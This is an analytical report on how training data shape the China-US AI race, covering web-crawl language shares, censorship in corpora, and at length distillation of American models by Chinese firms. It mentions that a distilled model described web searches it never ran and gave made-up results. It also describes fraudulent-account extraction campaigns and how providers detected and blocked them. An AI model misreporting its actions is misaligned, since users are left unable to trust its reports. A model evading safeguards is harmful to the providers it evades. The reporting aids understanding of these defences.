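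In CSET's account, the advantage goes to the country that first gets its data for a particular task into usable form. Somebody has to store the data digitally, clean them, label them and prepare them for training before engineers can experiment. A navy with ten thousand well-labelled sonar recordings, for example, is better placed to detect submarines than one with ten million recordings on unsorted tapes. CSET also expected that new methods might reduce the need for large collections of real-world data, but was unsure how well they would suit military needs.

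The war in Ukraine has since shown what useful military data look like. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered 2 million hours of footage since 2022. The footage shows camouflaged vehicles, smoke and soldiers trying not to be seen, which hardly ever appear in a delivery company's records. China has not fought a large war since 1979, and its large population does not make up for the lack of combat footage. Exercises, simulation and footage from other countries' wars may make up for part of it.

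With language models, training on general text can carry over to military work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions, on top of Meta's open-weight model Llama. They adapted the model with only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. This does not refute CSET's argument, which concerned commercial data and operational systems such as weapons and sensors. But staff officers also write, translate and summarise, and for those tasks a good general model can do most of what they need.

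More recent military writing shares CSET's emphasis. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue that armed forces rushing to deploy AI are competing on the wrong thing. They think the advantage lies in being able to collect and process data, build strong models from it and get those models into military systems. Consumer records would be a small part of that at best.

### Which data carry over

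A useful way to judge whether data gathered in China will help a product used elsewhere is to ask how much a human expert in the same work would have to relearn after moving abroad. A radiologist would not have to relearn anatomy. A taxi driver could still drive but would need to learn the streets and the local manners. A loan officer would have to relearn nearly everything, because the job consists of knowing how people in one place earn, spend and repay.

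Data gathered in one country are useful in another when they capture something that is the same in both, such as how faces change with age or bad light, how vehicles move, or the grammar of a language. A company has to gather data locally when its system depends on who lives in a place, what the rules are, what a given behaviour means there, or how an enemy hides. The takeaway orders and bicycle trips that Lee cited are mostly local in this sense. They can make a Chinese delivery app excellent in Chengdu, but the app may still need a lot of local data to work well in Munich.

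A system that already has the general skill doesn't need a vast amount of local data. A firm entering a new country may need a few months of mapping or a varied set of face images, and its competitors there may need much the same. Permission to operate there, which lets the firm collect that data, can then be worth more than another billion records from home.

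## What do Chinese language models learn from?

Language models depend much less on a presence abroad, because a developer in Hangzhou can download most of the same public text as one in San Francisco. Western data here means that public text and public code, most of which is in English.

### The open web

The largest public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages that anyone can use. It adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that English makes up 45.14% of the archive and Chinese 5.19%, or about 9 terabytes and 1 terabyte in a single crawl. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives similar shares of pages, 42.1% for English and 5.6% for Chinese, although 18.5% of the world's people speak English and 14.3% speak Chinese.

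Other estimates of the Chinese share of the web differ widely. The tracking company W3Techs, which counts websites rather than pages, puts it at 1.3%. *www state of multilingualism*, from the online language observatory OBDILCI, puts it at 19.04% of all web pages, almost level with English, but at only 2.77% on the million most visited sites. If the 19% figure is right, Common Crawl misses most Chinese pages. The Common Crawl shares are still more useful for assessing training data, because only the company that hosts a page can train on it if no crawler can reach it.

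A Chinese character takes up three bytes, so the Chinese part of one crawl contains at most about 330 billion characters, before anyone removes duplicates and spam. Developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Even by pooling many crawls, they can't get that many tokens from Chinese web pages alone.

Ready-made datasets are even more heavily English. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, English-only datasets account for 57.4% of the volume and Chinese-only ones for 1.0%. These figures understate how much Chinese data exists, since many Chinese developers publish on Alibaba's ModelScope instead. *No Language Data Left Behind* (Choi, Park and Song, 2025) examines the 700 most downloaded Hugging Face datasets that include Chinese. Of these, 148 paired Chinese with English, over twice the number for Japanese or Korean, and another 291 covered three or more languages.

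### What the developers disclose

Chinese developers publish how much text they train on, but not much about where they got it. In technical reports from December 2024 to August 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the Beijing company Zhipu disclosed the following:

| Model | Tokens | Languages and sources |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | More mathematics and code than in its predecessor, and more languages besides English and Chinese |
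| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects; text from PDF documents; textbooks, exercises and code that earlier Qwen models wrote |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 15.5 trillion | Web text, code, mathematics and reference knowledge, some of it in a model's rewording |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | 23 trillion | Mostly English and Chinese web pages, plus books, papers, social media and public code |

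Chinchilla had used 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. None of the four companies listed the websites its text came from, gave the split between English and Chinese, or disclosed how much of the text came from other models, including American ones. DeepSeek had been more open about V2 in May 2024. V2's 8.1 trillion training tokens included about 12% more Chinese than English. Developers that want a Chinese-heavy mixture can evidently put one together by pooling crawls or collecting pages themselves.

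DeepSeek also explained how it built a mathematics dataset from the public web, using a method that any competent team with enough computers could repeat. It trained a small classifier on known mathematical pages and ran it over Common Crawl to find similar ones. It then looked for websites where many pages had passed, added the mathematical pages the classifier had missed there to the training examples, and trained the classifier again. After four rounds it had 35.5 million pages containing 120 billion tokens.

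Some training data comes from less open sources. For a 2024 model that reads images, DeepSeek processed 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a library of mostly pirated books. Even from this source, DeepSeek took nearly five times as many English books as Chinese ones.

### Why there is so little good Chinese text

China has more than 1.1 billion internet users, but much of what they write stays inside apps. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) notes that WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share data with outside developers. People in China often publish essays on WeChat accounts, where Common Crawl can't collect them, while an American might use a public blog.

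Older pages have also disappeared. China's internet authorities counted 5.3 million websites in 2017 and 3.9 million in 2023. In 2024 the blogger He Jiayan searched Baidu for pages from 1998 to 2005 about Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, and got one result. Some owners stopped paying for servers when their readers moved to apps, and others probably removed old posts that might get them into trouble.

Censorship removes text and also changes the mix of what remains. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares five-word sequences from CulturaX, an open collection with 189.5 million Chinese documents from web crawls, with articles scripted by the state and articles from a Communist Party study app. It reports matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenums, which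 are periodic leadership meetings, 24% matched. A model trained on this collection will therefore learn from a lot of official wording on politics, but very little of it on subjects such as cooking or calculus.

The government is trying to increase the supply of training data. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the September announcement of version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a curated collection for training. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) describes a wider state plan from June to support the use of AI across industry. By the end of June, China had about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling 1,565 petabytes, according to official figures reported in *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (Zhu, 2026).

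That is over a million times the Chinese text in one Common Crawl release, so nearly all of it must be something other than prose, such as images, video and machine readings. Such data may be very useful for robots and factories, but it is less useful for a language model. In July, Chen cited analysts who still named scarcity and quality as problems for Chinese-language data.

### Spam in the vocabulary

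Before training a model, a developer builds its vocabulary of tokens. The usual method starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase becomes one token only if it was very common in the sample. Anyone who can read the vocabulary can therefore learn something about text the developer keeps secret.

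In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of polluted training data in the Chinese tokens of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Six experts, from fields that included Chinese linguistics and sociology, labelled every Chinese token of more than two characters. They classed 773, or 46.6%, as polluted, meaning undesirable, uncommon or useless. Of these, 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. The team then trained a model to label tokens in other vocabularies with the help of Google results. It flagged as polluted 1.00% of the long Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, 0.25% in GLM-4's and 0.17% in DeepSeek-V3's.

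This doesn't mean that nearly half of GPT-4o's Chinese training text was spam. Spammers repeat the same phrases many times, and the merging method picks up repetition. In mC4, a public collection drawn from Common Crawl, the researchers estimated from token ranks that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, and a manual check found 2.14%. One mC4 page was an ordinary news article with a gambling phrase repeated 67 times around it.

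The pollution affected GPT-4o, which correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and often failed even to repeat the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but almost absent from later training. The damage is limited because few people need an AI system to explain a betting site's name.

The comparison suggests that Chinese developers clean Chinese text better, or at least chose cleaner samples for their vocabularies. Knowing the language well helps, because some tokens only look harmless. One of GPT-4o's tokens means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. Here, the poor state of the Chinese web seems to have hurt an American company more than its Chinese rivals.

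### How English text helps a model answer in Chinese

A model has a limited number of parameters for predicting text in all the languages it is trained on. Learning long division separately in English and Chinese would waste parameters, so training tends to produce shared components for the subject matter and separate ones for reading and writing each language. Translations help connect the languages, as do numbers, formulas and code, which look much the same in both.

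In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that many of the same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt.

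An English physics textbook can therefore improve a model's physics in Chinese, so a shortage of Chinese physics textbooks matters less than the nine-to-one ratio in Common Crawl suggests. Moonshot translated mathematical material from other languages into English to train Kimi K2.

Transfer between languages is incomplete, though. When DeepSeek compared its mathematics collection with older, mostly English ones, it found that training on the older ones did little to improve results on Chinese problems and sometimes made them worse. Those tests used a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. Anthropic found more sharing between languages in a larger model than in a smaller one, so the problem has probably shrunk as models have grown.

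A gap in training data is harder to fix when people write down the missing knowledge in only one language, as with local customs, regional slang or the procedures of a county office. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites a test in which Chinese-made models beat Western ones on picture questions about daily life in Taiwan. It also cites Johns Hopkins University research on border disputes, in which models gave answers closer to India's position in Hindi and closer to China's in Chinese. The models had apparently learned both accounts without reconciling them.

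### American values in Chinese models

If Chinese models learn so much from English text, they might also pick up the opinions in it. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GPT and Claude. They used two questionnaires:

- **The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0** has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The comparison group was 517 Chinese and 515 American people.
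- **The World Values Survey** supplied 19 questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism can be justified. Here the comparison group was 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

Each model answered each questionnaire 20 times per condition. The conditions varied the language, English or Chinese, and whether the model was told to answer as a Chinese person, as an American or as nobody in particular. The researchers adjusted for a general tendency to give high or low ratings, so that only relative priorities counted. They then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched each person's.

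All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, models from Chinese companies leaned less toward the Americans, but the effect was only a tenth the size of the lean (0.03 against 0.30). Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity also reduced the lean only slightly. Much of the difference came from a few topics. The models and the Americans rated care for others far higher than the Chinese participants did, and were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex and less accepting of corporal punishment.

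The moral foundations result calls for some caution, because the average Chinese answer on that questionnaire was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese. But every model leaned much further toward the Americans than the Chinese average did, so this can't fully explain the result. Several models refused some of the World Values questions, and the main analysis left them out.

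Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes: English text, training on the outputs of American models, and the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and harmless. English text can hardly be the whole explanation. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the ten Chinese models, on the V2 collection, which contains more Chinese than English. Yet its answers to the moral foundations questionnaire leaned towards the Americans', like those of the other nine. That points to the later training, where the emphasis on avoiding harm matches the high ratings for care, though one small model isn't enough to establish the cause.

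### Did censorship hold Chinese models back?

In 2023 the Yale economist Stephen Roach predicted that censorship would seriously damage Chinese language models (*Stephen Roach thinks China is poorly positioned to capitalise on recent advances*). He argued that language models depend on the breadth of the text they learn from, and that Chinese censors had removed whole subjects, such as the Cultural Revolution and the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. China would therefore end up with "small language models". Roach admitted that nobody could measure the effect precisely, but he cited a score from Freedom House, an American democracy group, which gave China 2 out of 35 for freedom of online content when the average was 20. The first Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, had also been disappointing.

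This was wrong as a forecast about capability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports reasoning results that match those of the best closed models on many measures. Missing text should hurt factual knowledge most, yet DeepSeek's model beat every earlier open model by 20 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions.

Chinese developers can train on text that Chinese citizens aren't allowed to read, a distinction Roach overlooked. The national firewall keeps ordinary users away from foreign websites, but it has not kept DeepSeek from using Common Crawl. Forbidden subjects also make up a small part of all text, and a model doesn't need them to learn algebra or Python.

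Roach was closer to the truth about what the models would tell people. In February 2026 Ko put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's standard phrases and evasions. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English, and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language.

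Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers, with a second reviewer for unclear cases, so the test partly measures agreement with Taiwan's position. Refusals and scores of zero, however, don't depend on fine judgments. Ten questions are too few to support Ko's suggestion that Chinese companies deliberately tuned their models to persuade English speakers.

Missing text is probably not the main reason for these answers. Earlier research cited by Ko found that DeepSeek's R1 avoided political subjects across languages, as did models trained on its outputs. This suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid them, as Chinese rules on AI content encourage. Censored text still has some effect on models everywhere, since American developers also train on Chinese web pages. Several Western models did worse on Ko's questions in Chinese than in English.

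### What is closing

Site owners are closing more of the open web to crawlers. They can post a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found such a file on 55.6% of the million most visited sites, but many of these files only give directions to search engines. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, produced a better measure in 2024 by examining C4, a popular English collection made from Common Crawl. Robots.txt files fully closed about 5% of C4's text to AI developers, but over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

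Some owners now charge for text they used to give away. Press reports in 2024 put Google's deal with the forum Reddit at about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's with the newspaper group News Corp at over $250 million across five years. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut them up and scanned them.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these barriers hinder Chinese companies more than American ones. Licensing probably does, because the best-known deals all went to American developers, and an American publisher that sold its archive to a Chinese AI company would risk trouble with the US government.

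Crawler blocks may hinder Chinese firms less than Western ones, because robots.txt is only a request that crawlers can ignore. In 2024 the security company Kasada found ByteDance's crawler collecting pages at about 25 times the rate of OpenAI's. Copyright is also harder to enforce against companies in China. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, but those authors would struggle to collect from a company with its assets in Hangzhou.

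Chinese and Western firms can both still get older text, because Common Crawl keeps its past crawls online. New blocks and licences therefore mostly affect recent news and discussion, which matter for answering questions about current events but much less for mathematics or code.

Chinese owners of text are also restricting its use. Huaxia Publishing House recently printed a warning in a new translation forbidding its use for AI training. The largest closed collections belong to Tencent, which runs WeChat, and ByteDance, which runs Douyin, and both companies also build language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot own no such platform, so they may find a Chinese post on WeChat harder to obtain than an English post on a public blog.

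## How much do Chinese models owe to the outputs of American ones?

Chinese developers have clearly trained on the outputs of American models, and this has helped them most with reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much it helped. The public evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones, though some US officials believe it is. In this section, "Western data" means the answers, code and written reasoning produced by models such as GPT and Claude. A Chinese developer can download public web text from an archive, but it has to get model outputs from a competitor, whose terms usually forbid using them to build a rival.

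### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave the method its name in 2015. Their version uses the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "a fever and a stiff neck suggest", a teacher might give "meningitis" 90%, "flu" 9% and "arthritis" 1%. The student produces its own probabilities for the same sentence, and training reduces this loss:

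loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student starts with 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss is 0.59 (using natural logarithms). The loss reaches its minimum of 0.36 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A sentence from a medical textbook would have given the student only the word "meningitis". The student also learns from the teacher's probabilities that flu is a reasonable second guess and arthritis a poor one, so each example teaches it more.

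Hinton and colleagues also softened the probabilities during training by dividing the scores used to compute them by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 90%, 9% and 1% into about 70%, 22% and 7%, which gives the teacher's second- and third-ranked answers more weight in the student's training. When they knew the correct answer, they added the ordinary loss on that answer as a second term.

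A company can do this with its own models or with open-weight ones. A customer of a closed model can't, because the customer receives text, at most with the probabilities of a few leading tokens. What remains is to train on written answers:

1. Collect questions on whatever the student should learn.
2. Put them to the teacher and save the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. Throw out answers that are wrong or badly written. In mathematics, a program can do this by checking the final number.
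4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

The loss in the last step is the same as in pretraining, −Σ log qₜ, where qₜ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's t-th token. The student now trains only on the word the teacher sampled. If the teacher finished the sentence about the fever a million times, "meningitis" would turn up about 900,000 times, and the average loss would equal the loss in the original method. Written answers therefore contain the same information about the teacher, but a developer needs a great many to recover it.

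### What 5,000 answers did for a Qwen model

In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

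One of the papers is detailed enough to show what a student gains. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, worked mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers to mathematics problems from o1, OpenAI's first family of reasoning models, choosing ones in which the model checked and corrected itself. GPT-4o mini translated the answers into Chinese, which gave 10,750 pairs of questions and answers in the two languages. The team then used the pairs to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further, and tested it before and after:

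| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, first set (Auto-J) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Open-ended questions, second set (LIMA) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false claims in a question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three tests | 94.3 | 93.0 |

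The student model seems to have learned a way of working through problems. Its new training examples were all about mathematics, yet its answers to planning questions improved, probably because it had learned to consider alternatives and check its work. It learned almost no facts, and its answers sometimes described web searches it had not run, with made-up results. The exact size of the gains on open-ended questions is uncertain because the test used only 100 questions and three expert raters.

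Huang and colleagues also distilled tens of thousands of solutions into a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. It solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, while o1-preview solved 12. The paper's subtitle describes this as "surpassing" o1-preview, but a one-problem lead means little. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) adds that the distilled solutions actually came from o1-mini, which solved 21 problems, well above the Qwen model's 13. The comparison also omits the Qwen model's score before the extra training.

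DeepSeek published a cleaner comparison in January 2025, using its own R1 as the teacher. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the same AIME problems, against 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. For a small model, training on a stronger model's answers can evidently work much better than reinforcement learning, and it costs far less.

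The company papers in the Reuters review are also about smaller models. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small versions of Qwen. Researchers from the university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of coding agents. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which covers an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, describes a military unit that used GPT-3.5 to summarise source code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. These examples don't establish what the flagship models that compete with GPT and Claude were trained on. The evidence about those models comes almost entirely from the American companies and government.

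### The accusations

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models and those of other American developers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that the company called fraudulent. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to the Shanghai company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and ability to carry out long tasks, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning. When Anthropic released another Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

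DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026. By then Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, The Hacker News (2026) reported. One operation that Anthropic linked to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's summary of that story (2026). That is about nine times the total for all three companies in February.

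The US government itself made the charge in April, in a White House memo reported by ASIS International. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

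The companies are well placed to know that large-scale collection took place because they hold the request logs, and Anthropic matched some requests to particular researchers and senior staff. They are much less able to judge what the collected answers contributed, because they can't see the training that followed. They also have a stake in these claims, since they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and it used its February figures to argue that China's progress is not evidence that the controls have failed.

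### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot denies building its Kimi K3 model by distillation and credits its own innovations. Chinese officials also accuse American firms of similar practices.

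Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and American developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer who can get a model's answers can turn them into training data. Fedasiuk objects instead to the fraud that some companies allegedly used to get the answers.

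Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaching its contract. It is less clear whether distillation can also be theft of intellectual property. US Commerce Department officials raised that possibility with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting on cases that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitment. American developers are in an awkward position, since many writers and publishers are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment.

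A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Was it the main reason the gap narrowed?

DeepSeek's R1 is the best case for checking the official claim, because the agencies name it and DeepSeek published so much about how it works. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor, V3, on data distilled from twelve American models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, so their outputs can't have gone into the original R1. They could have gone into DeepSeek's later updates, some of which kept the same names. Older models on the list, such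 as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the original.

One DeepSeek experiment is also direct evidence that the company could get most of R1's reasoning ability without a teacher. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to the pretrained V3, with no worked answers to imitate, and the score on the AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later acknowledged that V3's pretraining text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so even this experiment was not entirely free of American outputs, though it was far from dependent on them. Fedasiuk likewise attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects an end to distillation attacks to "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

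The February figures don't fit the official claim very well either. Anthropic attributed more than 80 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet MiniMax's models were not far ahead of DeepSeek's. This is only a rough check, because the figures cover one American company and only the exchanges it detected. Also, 150,000 well-chosen answers may be plenty, since the Shanghai researchers got visible improvements from 5,000.

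A student model also has to be capable before it trains on another model's answers. The Qwen model in the experiment scored about 80 out of 100 on open-ended questions before it was trained on any answers from o1. To build a model like that, a Chinese developer still needs chips and engineers to pretrain it on trillions of tokens, some of which may also come from American models.

The best measurement on the other side comes from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the company trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap is large for a test of useful work, but it measures only the value of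 full reasoning over summaries. The report gives no score for a student trained without Claude's output.

Distillation probably mattered more in 2026 than it did for R1. The volumes Anthropic reported grew enormously, and the companies wanted skills in long coding and agent tasks. Reinforcement learning works less well for those skills than for competition mathematics, so records of how a teacher model completed such tasks are a valuable substitute. MiniMax's rush to use the newest Claude suggests it also considered them valuable.

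Settling the question would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs, and comparing the results. Only the Chinese developers could do that, and they have no reason to publish what they find. For now, distillation is plausibly an important cause of Chinese progress in coding and agent work, but the claim that it is the main cause of Chinese progress since 2024 is unproven and looks wrong for R1.

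### What a teacher's answers can't pass on

Huang and colleagues warned that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. This is true of plain imitation, because the loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher. But a developer can also filter the teacher's answers. If the teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student learns from more accurate answers than the teacher typically gives. The developer can combine several teachers, each chosen for what it does best, which the American agencies believe the Chinese companies are trying to do. It can then continue with reinforcement learning, where the student learns from its own attempts. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a grader can identify a good solution that it would not have produced itself.

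The remaining limit is timing. A student model can't copy a skill until a teacher model has it and the public can use it, and the developer then needs time to collect answers, train and test. Distillation can therefore keep a follower close behind, but it can't by itself put the follower ahead. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, suspects that China is content with this for now. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), he described a strategy of staying six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, then leaping ahead if the American market falters. That is a guess about Chinese intentions, and the leap would require research ability that a habit of copying may not build. Huang and colleagues warned that easy gains from distillation could leave young researchers without the skill to solve problems from first principles.

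A teacher model's answers also transfer little of its general knowledge, as the factual tests in Shanghai showed, unless the developer collects a vast number of answers. The developer still needs chips to train the student model and more chips to serve it to millions of customers. Reuters concluded from its documents that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller and cheaper systems but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

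Safeguards may not carry over either. In the Shanghai experiment, the score on one of the three safety tests fell from 92 to 86.5, even though the training examples were ordinary mathematics. Anthropic's main stated worry is also about lost safeguards. It says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Zhipu releases open-weight models, so users can remove any protections it adds.

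### What happened when American firms tightened their safeguards

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the same result as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The company restricted access to Claude's full reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, made repeated attempts more expensive, and closed tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says this cost it meaningful revenue, because distillers are paying customers and it turned away trillions of tokens of their traffic.

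Anthropic describes its evidence as early. It can count only the extraction it recognises, so its figures from before and after the change would both omit any distiller it failed to notice.

If distillation were the main source of Chinese progress, a fall of that size should soon delay Chinese releases. There has been one such delay. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Only one of Reuters' two anonymous sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The model's size, roughly 3 trillion parameters, may also have contributed, and the same source said that a new American rule on access to chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

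On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times the size. If that is true, the design is the kind of engineering progress that the two people close to Chinese developers had in mind.

After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it, Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Safeguards at two companies may therefore send distillers to others, which is why Anthropic has urged the rest of the industry to adopt similar defences. How much Moonshot loses by switching depends on how good the models it can still distil are at the skills it wants.

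Two months is too short for a fair test. Developers could train models released in autumn 2026 on answers they had collected earlier that year. The flagship models of 2027 will be better evidence, although the chip rule will make it hard to tell which restriction caused any slowdown.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on distillation by mid-November. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would have the government identify foreign companies that extract the capabilities of American models without permission. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List, which would require a licence for it to receive controlled American goods. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the bill as a way to buy time for safety work, but concedes that foreign companies could get around the sanctions.

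The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan introduced in October with the Democrat George Whitesides, is milder. It would direct NIST, the standards institute, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing among open models, which has helped the field advance.

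Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but by mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has warned of countermeasures. It is doubtful that a listing would achieve much. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for other reasons, and the American agencies say that it had still distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 alone by mid-2026.

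## Do Chinese rules help or hinder its AI firms?

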